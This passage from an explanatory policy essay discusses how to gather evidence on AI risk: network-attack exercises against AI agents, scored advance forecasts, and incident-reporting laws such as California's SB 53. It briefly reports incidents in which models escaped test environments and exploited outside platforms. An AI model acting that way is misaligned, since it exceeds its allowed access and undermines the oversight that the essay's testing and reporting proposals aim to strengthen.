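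Realistic exercises could test AI's hacking ability more cheaply. An AI agent could attack a copy of a company's network while the company's security staff defended it without knowing when the attack would come. Testers would record how often the agent succeeded, how quickly the staff noticed and whether they stopped it. Repeating the exercise with human attackers, with and without AI, would show how much the AI helped them.

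**Forecasts registered in advance** would make it harder to explain results away. Before a trial or a release, a company could publish the probability it assigns to a specific result by a specific date. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After a few dozen forecasts, outsiders could see whose warnings deserved attention. Active Site's forecasters did something close to this, which is how people know that the forecasters expected the models to help much more than the models did.

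**Incident reports** cover what happens outside tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Regulating too early can lock in bad rules, and regulating too late can leave people exposed. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it generates evidence for later rules, but they think California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

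In November 2026, California's government proposed expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Researchers can compare Waymo's safety with that of human drivers because regulators collect its crash reports and the company publishes its mileage. Reports of AI incidents would similarly need to include how much the AI was used. They should also name the model, describe the safeguards that were active and include near misses, such as an attack that monitoring stopped. Developers can't report what people do with downloaded models, so police and cybersecurity agencies would have to record whether attackers used AI and whether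 it made a difference.
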